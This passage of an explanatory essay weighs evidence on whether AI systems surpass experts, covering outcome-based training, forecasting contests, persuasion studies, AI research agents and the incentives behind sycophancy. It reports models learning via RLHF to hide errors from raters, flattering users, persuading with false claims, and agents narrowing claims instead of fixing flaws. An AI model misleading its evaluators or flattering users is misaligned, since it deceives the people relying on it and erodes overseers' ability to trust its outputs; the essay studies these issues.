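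They then tested the network on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not seen. Its predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The predictions also accounted for 43% of the difference in pain between Black patients and the others, while the grades accounted for only 9%. The network predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it wasn't simply detecting race. The X-rays evidently contained signs of pain that the standard grade misses. Training a network to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for finding those signs.

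This does not quite show that the network beat the radiologists at their own task, because the grade measures damage to the joint rather than pain, and radiologists who practised predicting pain might improve too. Most of the variation in pain also remained unexplained, and the researchers could not tell which features the network was using. A network trained on outcomes can also miss things if its data leaves out some patients. When the researchers removed Black patients from the training set, the network lost about half its advantage over the grades in explaining the racial difference in pain.

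The RLHF formula, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales, also shows how an outcome reward can correct a mistake a language model learned from experts. Suppose, with invented figures, that every expert gets a question wrong and a model trained on their writing answers it correctly once in a thousand attempts. If the raters share the experts' mistake, training on their approval makes the right answer even rarer. If the developers instead give a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, the probability of the right answer rises to about 13% with β at 5 and about 96% with β at 10.

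By the same formula, though, if the right answer comes up only once in a million attempts, a β of 10 raises its probability to only about 2%, and if it never comes up, its probability stays at zero. Developers can partly overcome this by starting with easier problems and continuing from the improved model, but a system that learns from outcomes must still produce a better answer by chance before training can reinforce it.

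Single outcomes may also reveal very little. Suppose experts give a 50% chance to a kind of event that happens 60% of the time. It takes about a hundred comparable, independent cases before the observed frequency is likely to differ from 50% by two standard errors. A bank can collect that many loans in a week, but a military strategist has too few comparable wars to study.

### Searching with a reliable checker

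A system can also surpass experts by trying more possibilities than they can. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers, largely because it examined possible continuations much faster and more accurately than a person can. A language model can search similarly by writing thousands of answers and keeping those that pass a test.

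If each attempt has a probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that is right on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of finding the answer in a thousand attempts, and a 99% chance in five thousand. Repeated attempts help only if something can recognise the right answer. A computer program can do this for mathematical proofs written in a formal language by checking every step.

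A slightly unreliable checker can ruin the search. Suppose a model solves a problem about once in a thousand attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In a thousand attempts it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so around nine in ten of the answers it accepts are wrong. More attempts won't help, because the accepted wrong answers increase in the same proportion as the right ones. The checker's error rate has to be well below the model's success rate, which is very low on the hardest problems.

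People can check an AI's work where there is no formal test, because they can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. Cunningham cites a model trained on people's evaluations of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters rewarded. Even taken at face value, the result shows the model surpassing people at writing summaries, not at judging them. If experts share a false belief, they will reject a summary that contradicts it, and a longer search for summaries they approve of will only find more persuasive versions of their mistake.

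### Mistakes that every expert shares

In 2000, when the ginkgo trial was beginning, every specialist could have wrongly believed that the capsules prevent dementia. In that case, a model that averaged their opinions would have given the same wrong answer, only more consistently. Selecting the best-informed specialist would not have helped, because they were all wrong. Combining their knowledge could have helped if separate correct findings together implied that ginkgo would fail. But a model trained to predict what specialists write would still tend to repeat their shared conclusion.

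Predicting records is more promising. If the training text had included thousands of patients' records of what they took and what happened to them, a model might have learned that ginkgo made no difference. It would also have had to account for differences between people who buy supplements and people who don't. The trial avoided that problem by giving some people a placebo, and a system rewarded for predicting its result would have had to depart from the specialists' belief. Search could have produced the right answer at any time, but nobody had a reliable way to check it until 2008.

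AI can correct an error that every expert shares only by using information from outside their shared opinion, whether from recorded observations, outcomes or a dependable checker, or sometimes by combining correct facts that the experts have failed to put together. The case that AI can surpass whole professions is strong in mathematics and games, where such outside information is plentiful, and reasonable in parts of medicine. It is much weaker in fields where AI can learn only from what experts agree on.

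Yudkowsky and Soares would extend it to those fields. They argue that an AI can learn general habits of reasoning and apply them faster and with fewer mistakes than people do. A system that had learned from thousands of finished trials how weak evidence misleads doctors might have doubted ginkgo in 2000, even without a result for ginkgo itself. They concede that the skills of the 2025 models they wrote about did not seem general enough to beat the best people at the most visionary research. The hope that AI will surpass experts on questions nobody can check depends on skill carrying over from questions whose answers can be checked.

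## How AI systems have compared with experts

By late 2026, AI systems had beaten skilled people at persuading strangers in text chats and had roughly matched the best forecasters, but they had failed a small test of open-ended research. The standards used to judge these results range from proofs that a computer can check to the opinions of the researchers who posed the questions.

### Answers that a proof or program can settle

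Open problems in mathematics are a demanding test of AI, because no expert has solved them and a proof is right or wrong regardless of what mathematicians expected. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters, recalls doubting that language models could produce insights near the frontiers of human knowledge until they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

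AI can outperform every human expert on particular questions. How often it would do so is harder to tell, because people hear much more about the problems AI solves than about the ones it fails to solve.

Some work on AI itself is nearly as easy to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several contests scored by a program. In one, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) searched for faster ways to train a small language model and reportedly beat the human baseline. In another, agents working in parallel improved a method for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and again did better than people. The groups that ran the agents reported these results themselves, and the human baseline in the second contest was limited.

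### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. While the Cup was still running, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus had given an AI system a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In the spring Cup, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third.

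Luck matters a great deal over about fifty questions. Only two of the people and two of the bots in the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, and Preseen missed the summer top five. Suppose again that one forecaster says 70% and another says 60% about events whose real chance is 70%. The worse forecaster would still finish ahead in about 22% of fifty-question contests. Luck affects the winner's score even more in a large field. If a hundred equally good forecasters entered and their scores varied independently, the winner would typically finish about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone.

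One AI's victory is therefore weak evidence that it is the best forecaster. Three AI systems finishing in the top five is better evidence, though bots often use the same few language models and so may be right or wrong together. Telling the Future compares the Cups to exhibition matches, and that caution deserves some weight because it comes from someone who works with one of the competing companies.

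Metaculus runs a stricter comparison. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of the site's professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one forecast and did the same for a group of leading bots. It picked those bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot into the group.

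The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros, on a scale where zero means the two were equal. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be the better one. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03, a clear defeat. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

The Pros still looked stronger as individuals. Nine of the ten scored higher than every individual bot, although the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Combining the bots helped a lot, since the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Adding more bots stopped helping after about ten, because the later ones were worse. Whether AI had caught up by April therefore depends on whether one compares individuals or teams. The contest also closed before several newer models came out, and the best of Metaculus's own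 bots ran GPT-5.1.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on many more questions. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data, as Epoch AI points out. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of figures such as share prices.

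In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would close the gap in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had probably closed it. If one system, from the company Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute judged the results more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI outperforming them.

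Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the statistical method used to compare forecasts from different times becomes less reliable every month. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should answer much of this objection.

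Another weakness of the market questions is that the test supplies the current market price, so a forecaster can do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the results on 11 August 2026, when ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. Their scores on these questions may be similar partly because both stayed close to the price. Good Judgment also suspects that some entrants just look up the live price when they submit.

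Elsewhere, some people have used AI to beat the market price and make money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Profits are hard to fake, but they don't show that AI beats experts, because anyone with an account can be on the losing side of a bet. Alexander attributes part of such gains to speed and diligence, since an AI can look for mispriced questions across hundreds of markets a week. The developer told Alexander that he could not repeat his gains because his AI had already taken the easy money.

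Later in 2026, Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. He was less confident about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on these, apparently because it did not fully grasp the concept. Experts Alexander spoke to believed AI still trailed top superforecasters on them. Governments mostly need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and good scores on ordinary questions may not carry over to such conditional forecasts.

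### Persuasion

Studies of persuasion use a different kind of ground truth, which is how the people being persuaded respond. They report their opinions before and after, or decide whether to give money, so nobody has to judge the quality of the argument. This measures whether the argument persuaded them, not whether its conclusion is true.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Afterwards they rated the position again, and the researchers compared the change in their ratings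 with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Effect of the people (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | No notice; £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice; £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice; £140 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
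| 56 elite debaters | 21 days' notice and about eight hours of paid research; £30 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the policy positions for everyone. In the two experiments that included debaters, none of the 318 people had an estimated persuasiveness above the AI average.

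Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier chats had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims. Measured within each experiment separately, AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

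The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage comes from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The number of claims closely correlated with how persuasive each group of people or AI systems was, and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. Listeners were barely more likely to feel that a partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). An AI can therefore be more persuasive than experts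 without being more accurate.

In the fourth experiment, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

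Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their chats, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

Some of the rules may have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the chats, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaigner could paste in prepared answers. Experts might also do better face to face, or with people who already trust them. The results are strong evidence about text chats between strangers, where an AI's speed helps it most.

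### Open-ended research

Much research has no score to improve. Someone has to decide which idea is worth testing and what evidence would settle it, and then other researchers judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of research using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

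They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and time on rented graphics processors. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who were asked about this beforehand and answered, nine expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

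The agents made mistakes when those ideas ran into problems. They dropped ambitious hypotheses within hours, after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. After a few failed attempts to build a detector from signals inside the model, one agent concluded that no such signals could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A repeat of the second task with OpenAI's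 GPT-5.6 Sol had similar weaknesses, although that agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different one. Nobody graded the human papers in the same way, so the scores measure how far the agents fell short of a conference standard, not exactly how far they trailed the experts. The researchers include Narayanan and Kapoor. The team disclosed that some of its core members are known for thinking runaway superintelligence unlikely, and it released the reviews so that others could check its interpretation. Some of the faults, such as tests too small to support their conclusions, can hardly be a matter of taste.

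Anonymous peer review would remove some of the bias but make the results depend a lot on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are accepted. In one trial that reported every attempt, one of three AI-written papers scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop.

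Kirgis and colleagues could not use the strongest model available for this work because Anthropic had deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's ability to do frontier AI research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. Repeating the work with newer systems could produce different results.

### What spoils a comparison

Leaked answers are a particular risk when developers test an AI on events that have already happened. Developers try to hide later news from the AI, but an article from after the event can slip through, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. One system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of forecasting tests, reports that the system's developers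 found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Knowing the answers to 3% of the questions would improve a score of 0.111 by about 0.003, which is the size of the AIA Forecaster's lead.

Experts can lose to AI because the test takes away their tools. A doctor who isn't allowed to look anything up performs worse than the same doctor at work. In forecasting, those tools now include AI. The review cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A test that bans such help may be useful for measuring unaided skill, but it doesn't show whether replacing the experts would improve anything.

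A ranking can also make an average forecaster look like one of the best. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among those the bot was also 33rd, below the middle. The opposite mistake makes AI look worse than it is. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results complained that the results compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters.

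Using expert judgment as the ground truth, as the supplement study did with physicians, is also a problem in open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues' graders could have accepted an approach unlike their own, but they might not have recognised an idea better than theirs. This limitation matters little when an agent's work is plainly poor, but it matters much more once the work becomes good.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions

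These results are most relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The contest between Metaculus's bot team and its Pros comes closest to a fair test of forecasting, and the result was too close to call. Narayanan and Kapoor's defenders can reply that a close result is to be expected if trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. They can add that the Pro "team" was a statistical combination of ten people's forecasts, and that forecasters who discuss a question together might do better. Also, only some of the questions were geopolitical.

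*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models in their own work. The prediction allowed the human side only simple tools, so if AI helped the Pros in this contest, the bots drew level with stronger opponents than the prediction described, which counts against its defenders. Still, the prediction has not been refuted so far. The bots' rise from −20.03 to −1.25 in a year was fast, but it can't show whether they will stop at the human level, because they would have had to climb to that level either way.

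The persuasion prediction has not been disproved, mainly because of its wording. In these experiments, as in the earlier tests Narayanan and Kapoor discussed, people were asked only to change their minds or give a little to charity, and nobody was talked into serious harm.

The reasoning behind the prediction held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor named persuasion as a field where people are already close to the best possible performance, yet AI beat world-champion debaters who had prepared for weeks. When AI had to write at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and Narayanan and Kapoor had always named slowness as people's main weakness. This is a fair defense of their reasoning, but it also means that speed can be decisive in an ordinary conversation as well as in chess. A company or political campaign that uses AI to persuade people by text has no reason to slow it down.

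## The case that approval and profit reward convenient answers

People who expect AI systems to tell users what they want to hear point to the incentives of the companies that build and sell them. Developers train on human approval because it is easier to measure than truth, and customers may approve of being told they are right. Companies that sell AI earn more when customers come back, and they have their own interests in what the public believes. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of it suggests the opposite.

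### Approval as a stand-in for truth

A developer who wanted accurate answers would reward correctness. But checking whether an answer is correct may take several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do for every answer used in training. Developers therefore use ratings from individual people, who work quickly and miss things, and then a reward model's predictions of those ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) treats correctness, human ratings and predicted ratings as three different rewards. People can give high ratings to wrong answers, and the reward model can predict their ratings incorrectly.

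A language model may learn to write something plainly bad if the reward model wrongly predicts what people like, but people can reject that output. When people themselves approve wrong answers, the reward model learns their mistake and nobody in the process notices. Wen and colleagues mention that people tend to approve assertive, sycophantic and long-winded answers even when they are flawed.

More ratings won't correct mistakes that raters share. When Wen and colleagues asked students to judge whether computer programs worked, the students' verdicts correlated 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between their verdicts would have been only about 0.24 (0.49 squared).

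An invented example shows how often raters must catch errors for truth to win. Suppose they approve a true but unwelcome answer 60% of the time. They approve a false but welcome one 90% of the time if they miss the error, and never if they spot it. If they spot a share d of the errors, the false answer's approval rate is

0.9 × (1 − d),

which is above 60% whenever d is below one third. Raters who catch three errors in ten still favour the falsehood, by 63% to 60%, and training can then widen that small lead.

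The share of errors raters must catch for the true answer to earn more approval depends on how much more they like the welcome one. If they liked both equally until they noticed an error, catching any errors at all would be enough. If they still approved 30% of the falsehoods they caught, because they enjoyed them, they would have to catch half.

The share of errors that raters catch can also fall, because a model earns more approval when its errors are harder to see. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, people rejected 59% of a model's wrong answers to reading questions before RLHF and 35% afterwards. Those questions had no particularly welcome answer, so the figures show only that detection can fall to about the level at which the outcome in the example reverses.

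The argument also assumes that raters prefer falsehoods they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three large collections of human choices between answers. An AI grader judged how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The researchers worked at Meta, which has a commercial interest in the result, but their grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

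In the HH-RLHF dataset, paid workers chose answers as if they had asked the questions. They preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew raters from five countries to study differing values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

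Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying for a commercial product because its voters judge replies to their own messages.

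*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater found one better or merely more agreeable. This is a persuasive argument that collecting more data of the same kind won't remove it. But the Community Alignment dataset also consists of choices between answers, and it shows almost no overall bias towards agreement, so the bias evidently depends on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

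A weak preference moves a model less when the model is already sure of its answer. In the earlier ginkgo example, training raised the probability of "yes" from 30% to 76%. The same training would raise a probability of 1% to only about 7%. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect almost vanishes when a model is confident of the answer regardless of what the user believes. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on the questions a model knows least about.

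They also show that raters can favour the truth on average and still train a model to flatter. In an invented example, every correction earns a reward of 1, nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 2. A model that starts by agreeing half the time will agree 38% of the time after weak training (β at 1), but 94% of the time after strong training (β at 5), because strong training makes it give the few charming answers almost every time.

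### Customers who like to be right

A developer who could train for accuracy might still not do so if customers preferred something else. Mullainathan and Shleifer's *The Market for News* (2005) presents a model in which competition doesn't make news reporting more accurate, although economists usually expect competition to improve a product.

In their model, a newspaper receives some data and decides how far to slant its report. It slants by leaving facts out, without inventing any. Readers already hold a belief and dislike reports that contradict it, but they also dislike slant. In simpler notation than theirs, a reader's satisfaction falls by

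a × (report − belief)² + c × (report − data)²,

where a is the taste for agreement and c is the dislike of slant. The report that satisfies the reader most is a weighted average:

report = (a × belief + c × data) / (a + c).

Suppose all readers believe that ginkgo cuts the risk of dementia by 30%, the evidence says 0%, and readers value confirmation of their belief (a) as much as accuracy (c). The report that satisfies them most then says 15%. A newspaper with no competitors prints 15% because it can charge more for the report readers prefer. If a competitor arrives and prints 0%, readers like it less, and the first paper can set a price that keeps them all. The competitor therefore does better to print 15% too, so the papers compete on price and readers get the same slant for less money. If readers wanted only information (a = 0), even a newspaper with no competitors would report 0%.

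The result changes when readers disagree. If their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a single newspaper slants towards the middle, provided the beliefs aren't too far apart for one paper to serve everyone. Two competing papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond their most extreme readers, because similar papers have to cut their prices. Each is more slanted than the single paper, but someone who reads both can recover what each left out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that diversity among readers does more for accuracy than competition does.

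A newspaper prints one version for everybody, whereas a chatbot can give each user a different answer. If we extend the 2005 model to chatbots, each user becomes an audience in which everyone agrees, and competing providers all slant towards that user's belief. A moderate user no longer has to choose between two extreme papers, so a tailored answer may be less slanted than a partisan one. But consulting a second chatbot no longer helps, because any provider that knows what the user believes has the same reason to leave out the same facts. The woman who takes ginkgo would do better to compare answers with her sceptical neighbour, or to ask without revealing what she hopes.

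Current models agree more when they know about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The study used invented users and questions written to invite agreement, so the size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary use.

How much slant the model predicts depends on a and c. Some evidence suggests that people like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic model. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 people picked the sycophantic chatbot after trying three, mostly because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was more useful. In *AI Chatbots and Trust*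 (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a news report that participants in one study couldn't tell sycophantic answers from objective ones. People can't dislike a slant they don't notice, so c may be small.

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* goes further, arguing that few people care about high-quality analysis at all. It argues that popular commentators succeed through marketing and sounding confident, while forecasting systems that outperform them remain a niche interest. The essay comes from a developer of tools for such analysis and offers little data, but it fairly describes who becomes famous.

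In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence against the idea that people increasingly want flattery. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Others talked to a version the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. People found that version slightly less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

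This fits the newspaper model better than it might seem to, because readers in the model want a compromise between their belief and the data, and slant beyond a certain point pleases them less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that providers may already have found roughly the level users like. They didn't test a chatbot franker than the ordinary one, so their experiment can't show whether people would have preferred one.

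Their main finding is that sycophantic advice can still be informative. The ordinary chatbot moved the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it reduced errors on questions with a right answer. The ginkgo example works the same way. A reader who believed 30% and trusted a report of 15% would end up nearer the truth, though not as near as if she had read an accurate report.

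### What providers want

Training on approval can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. OpenAI blamed an overly flattering version of GPT-4o partly on giving users' short-term feedback too much weight. Schneier's claim that nothing about the technology makes chatbots sycophantic is therefore too strong. He also argues that companies made them sycophantic for profit, and a company that knows about the problem but doesn't fix it because flattered users come back has made a commercial decision.

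Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They found that every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but found no significant increase in this imbalance since 2024. The profit motive may explain why sycophancy persists, but there is little sign so far that competition for repeat use is making newer models more sycophantic.

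Advertising gives providers another reason to keep people talking. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), a theoretical paper on strategic communication, describes the concern that social media platforms funded by targeted advertising pursue engagement at the expense of accuracy. Advertisers may also care about particular answers. If a supplement company bought ads in a chatbot, the provider would have a reason to leave out the ginkgo trial, even to the sceptical neighbour who would have liked to hear about it.

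Providers also want to avoid criticism. An answer such as "may have some benefits" gives believers and sceptics little to complain about, and nobody can easily prove it wrong. A provider that gives everyone the same answer is in a similar position to the single newspaper with a divided audience, which slants towards the middle regardless of the evidence.

The conflict of interest is strongest when the question is about AI itself. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether companies should slow down AI development, and the system has good reason to conclude that its developer is taking unacceptable risks. The developer could train that view away by telling raters to mark such answers down or by supplying more reassuring answers as examples. The developer would have a motive to do this even if customers wanted a frank answer.

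Competition would be a poor safeguard here, because developers all have an interest in being allowed to continue. Someone who compared several companies' systems might find them all reassuring and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. If the danger was real, people might discover the error too late to act on it.

A motive and a method fall well short of showing that any developer has done this. Outsiders would also struggle to recognise it, because better training could change a model's answers too. A model might be gloomy about AI only because it had read a lot of gloomy writing, and learning to weigh evidence better would correct that. Researchers with access to a model from before and after approval training could check whether it became more relaxed about AI but not about other risky industries. If it did, and the evidence didn't justify the difference, the suspicion would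 be much stronger.

### When users find out later

The case depends on people approving an answer before they learn whether it was right, and on the provider losing little if they later find out it was wrong. Suppose a convenient falsehood earns the provider an extra $1 from each customer, but each customer who discovers it takes away $20 of future business. The falsehood then loses money if more than one customer in twenty finds out. If it also damaged the provider's reputation among other customers, even fewer discoveries would make it unprofitable.

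Customers who notice a chatbot's sycophancy don't always leave, however. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed it in ChatGPT, stopped conversing with it and kept it only for practical tasks. The provider loses only part of these users' business. Their choice may be sensible, because mistakes in practical tasks often come to light quickly. The paper also reports that many users believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged, though this is better evidence of how much they trusted the company than of its motives.

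Discovering an error late doesn't correct the training either, unless someone records it. A rater who approved an answer after three minutes usually won't hear a year later that it was wrong, and the reward model still reflects the original approval. If code crashes the same afternoon, an AI developer can collect the complaint and train on it, but in the case of the ginkgo capsules, the woman may never have a complaint to make.

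## The case that accuracy pays and can be trained

People who expect AI systems to tell the truth accept that training on human approval can produce flattery. But they argue that providers lose business when customers find out they were misled, and that developers have better ways to score an answer than asking whether a rater liked it. Both arguments are strongest where someone soon learns whether the answer was right.

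### Reputation when customers find out

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspaper model, slant comes from readers who like having their beliefs confirmed. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) showed that slant can arise even when readers only want the truth. A reader who can't check a report judges its source partly by whether the report sounds plausible. If she is fairly sure that ginkgo works, a newspaper that says otherwise looks careless to her. According to *Spin Cycle*, a summary of the research from the Chicago Booth business school, a firm that cares about its reputation for accuracy will therefore hesitate to report evidence its customers won't believe, even if it thinks the evidence is true.

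A simplified example with invented figures shows how this could affect a chatbot. Suppose the woman who takes ginkgo thinks there is a 70% chance that it works. Excellent chatbots always read the evidence correctly, while ordinary ones do so 80% of the time, and she thinks hers is equally likely to be either. If both kinds report what they find, she expects an excellent one to say "no" 30% of the time and an ordinary one 38% of the time. Hearing "no" therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that her chatbot is excellent from 50% to 44%, while hearing "yes" raises it to 53%.

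Now suppose the chatbot is an ordinary one and its evidence points to "no". Its provider also started out 70% sure of "yes", so it now thinks "no" is 63% likely to be right. If the woman will never learn the truth, the provider earns more trust by telling her "yes". If she will learn it, she will conclude from a wrong answer that the chatbot isn't excellent, while a right answer will raise her estimate of the chance that it is excellent to 56%. Her estimate will then average 35% if the chatbot says "no" and 20% if it says "yes", so the provider does better to be honest. With these figures, honesty earns the provider more trust on average once the chance that she learns the truth exceeds about 38%.

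In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slant shrinks when customers get independent evidence of what was true. They also found that slant can leave everyone worse off, including the firms, which gives a provider some reason to want a way to prove its honesty. Competition can help too, because one source may report what another left out. Mullainathan and Shleifer were less hopeful about competition because the readers in their model preferred slant.

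However, a provider that fears exposure may become vague instead of accurate. In the example, if the truth will come out, an honest "no" leaves the ordinary chatbot with an expected standing of 35%, below the 50% it started with. It could keep the 50% by answering "may have some benefits", as long as the woman doesn't hold the vagueness against it. Making the truth more likely to come out removes the reward for a false "yes" but doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

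### Customers who keep score

Companies that buy AI to write software can readily find out which provider is more accurate. Faulty code makes their tests fail or their website crash, often on the same day, and they buy the same kind of work repeatedly. Suppose one provider's code fails 10% of the time and another's fails 5% of the time. A company would need to try each on about 220 independent tasks for the difference to reach two standard errors. A big software team could do that quickly and repeat the comparison when a new model came out.

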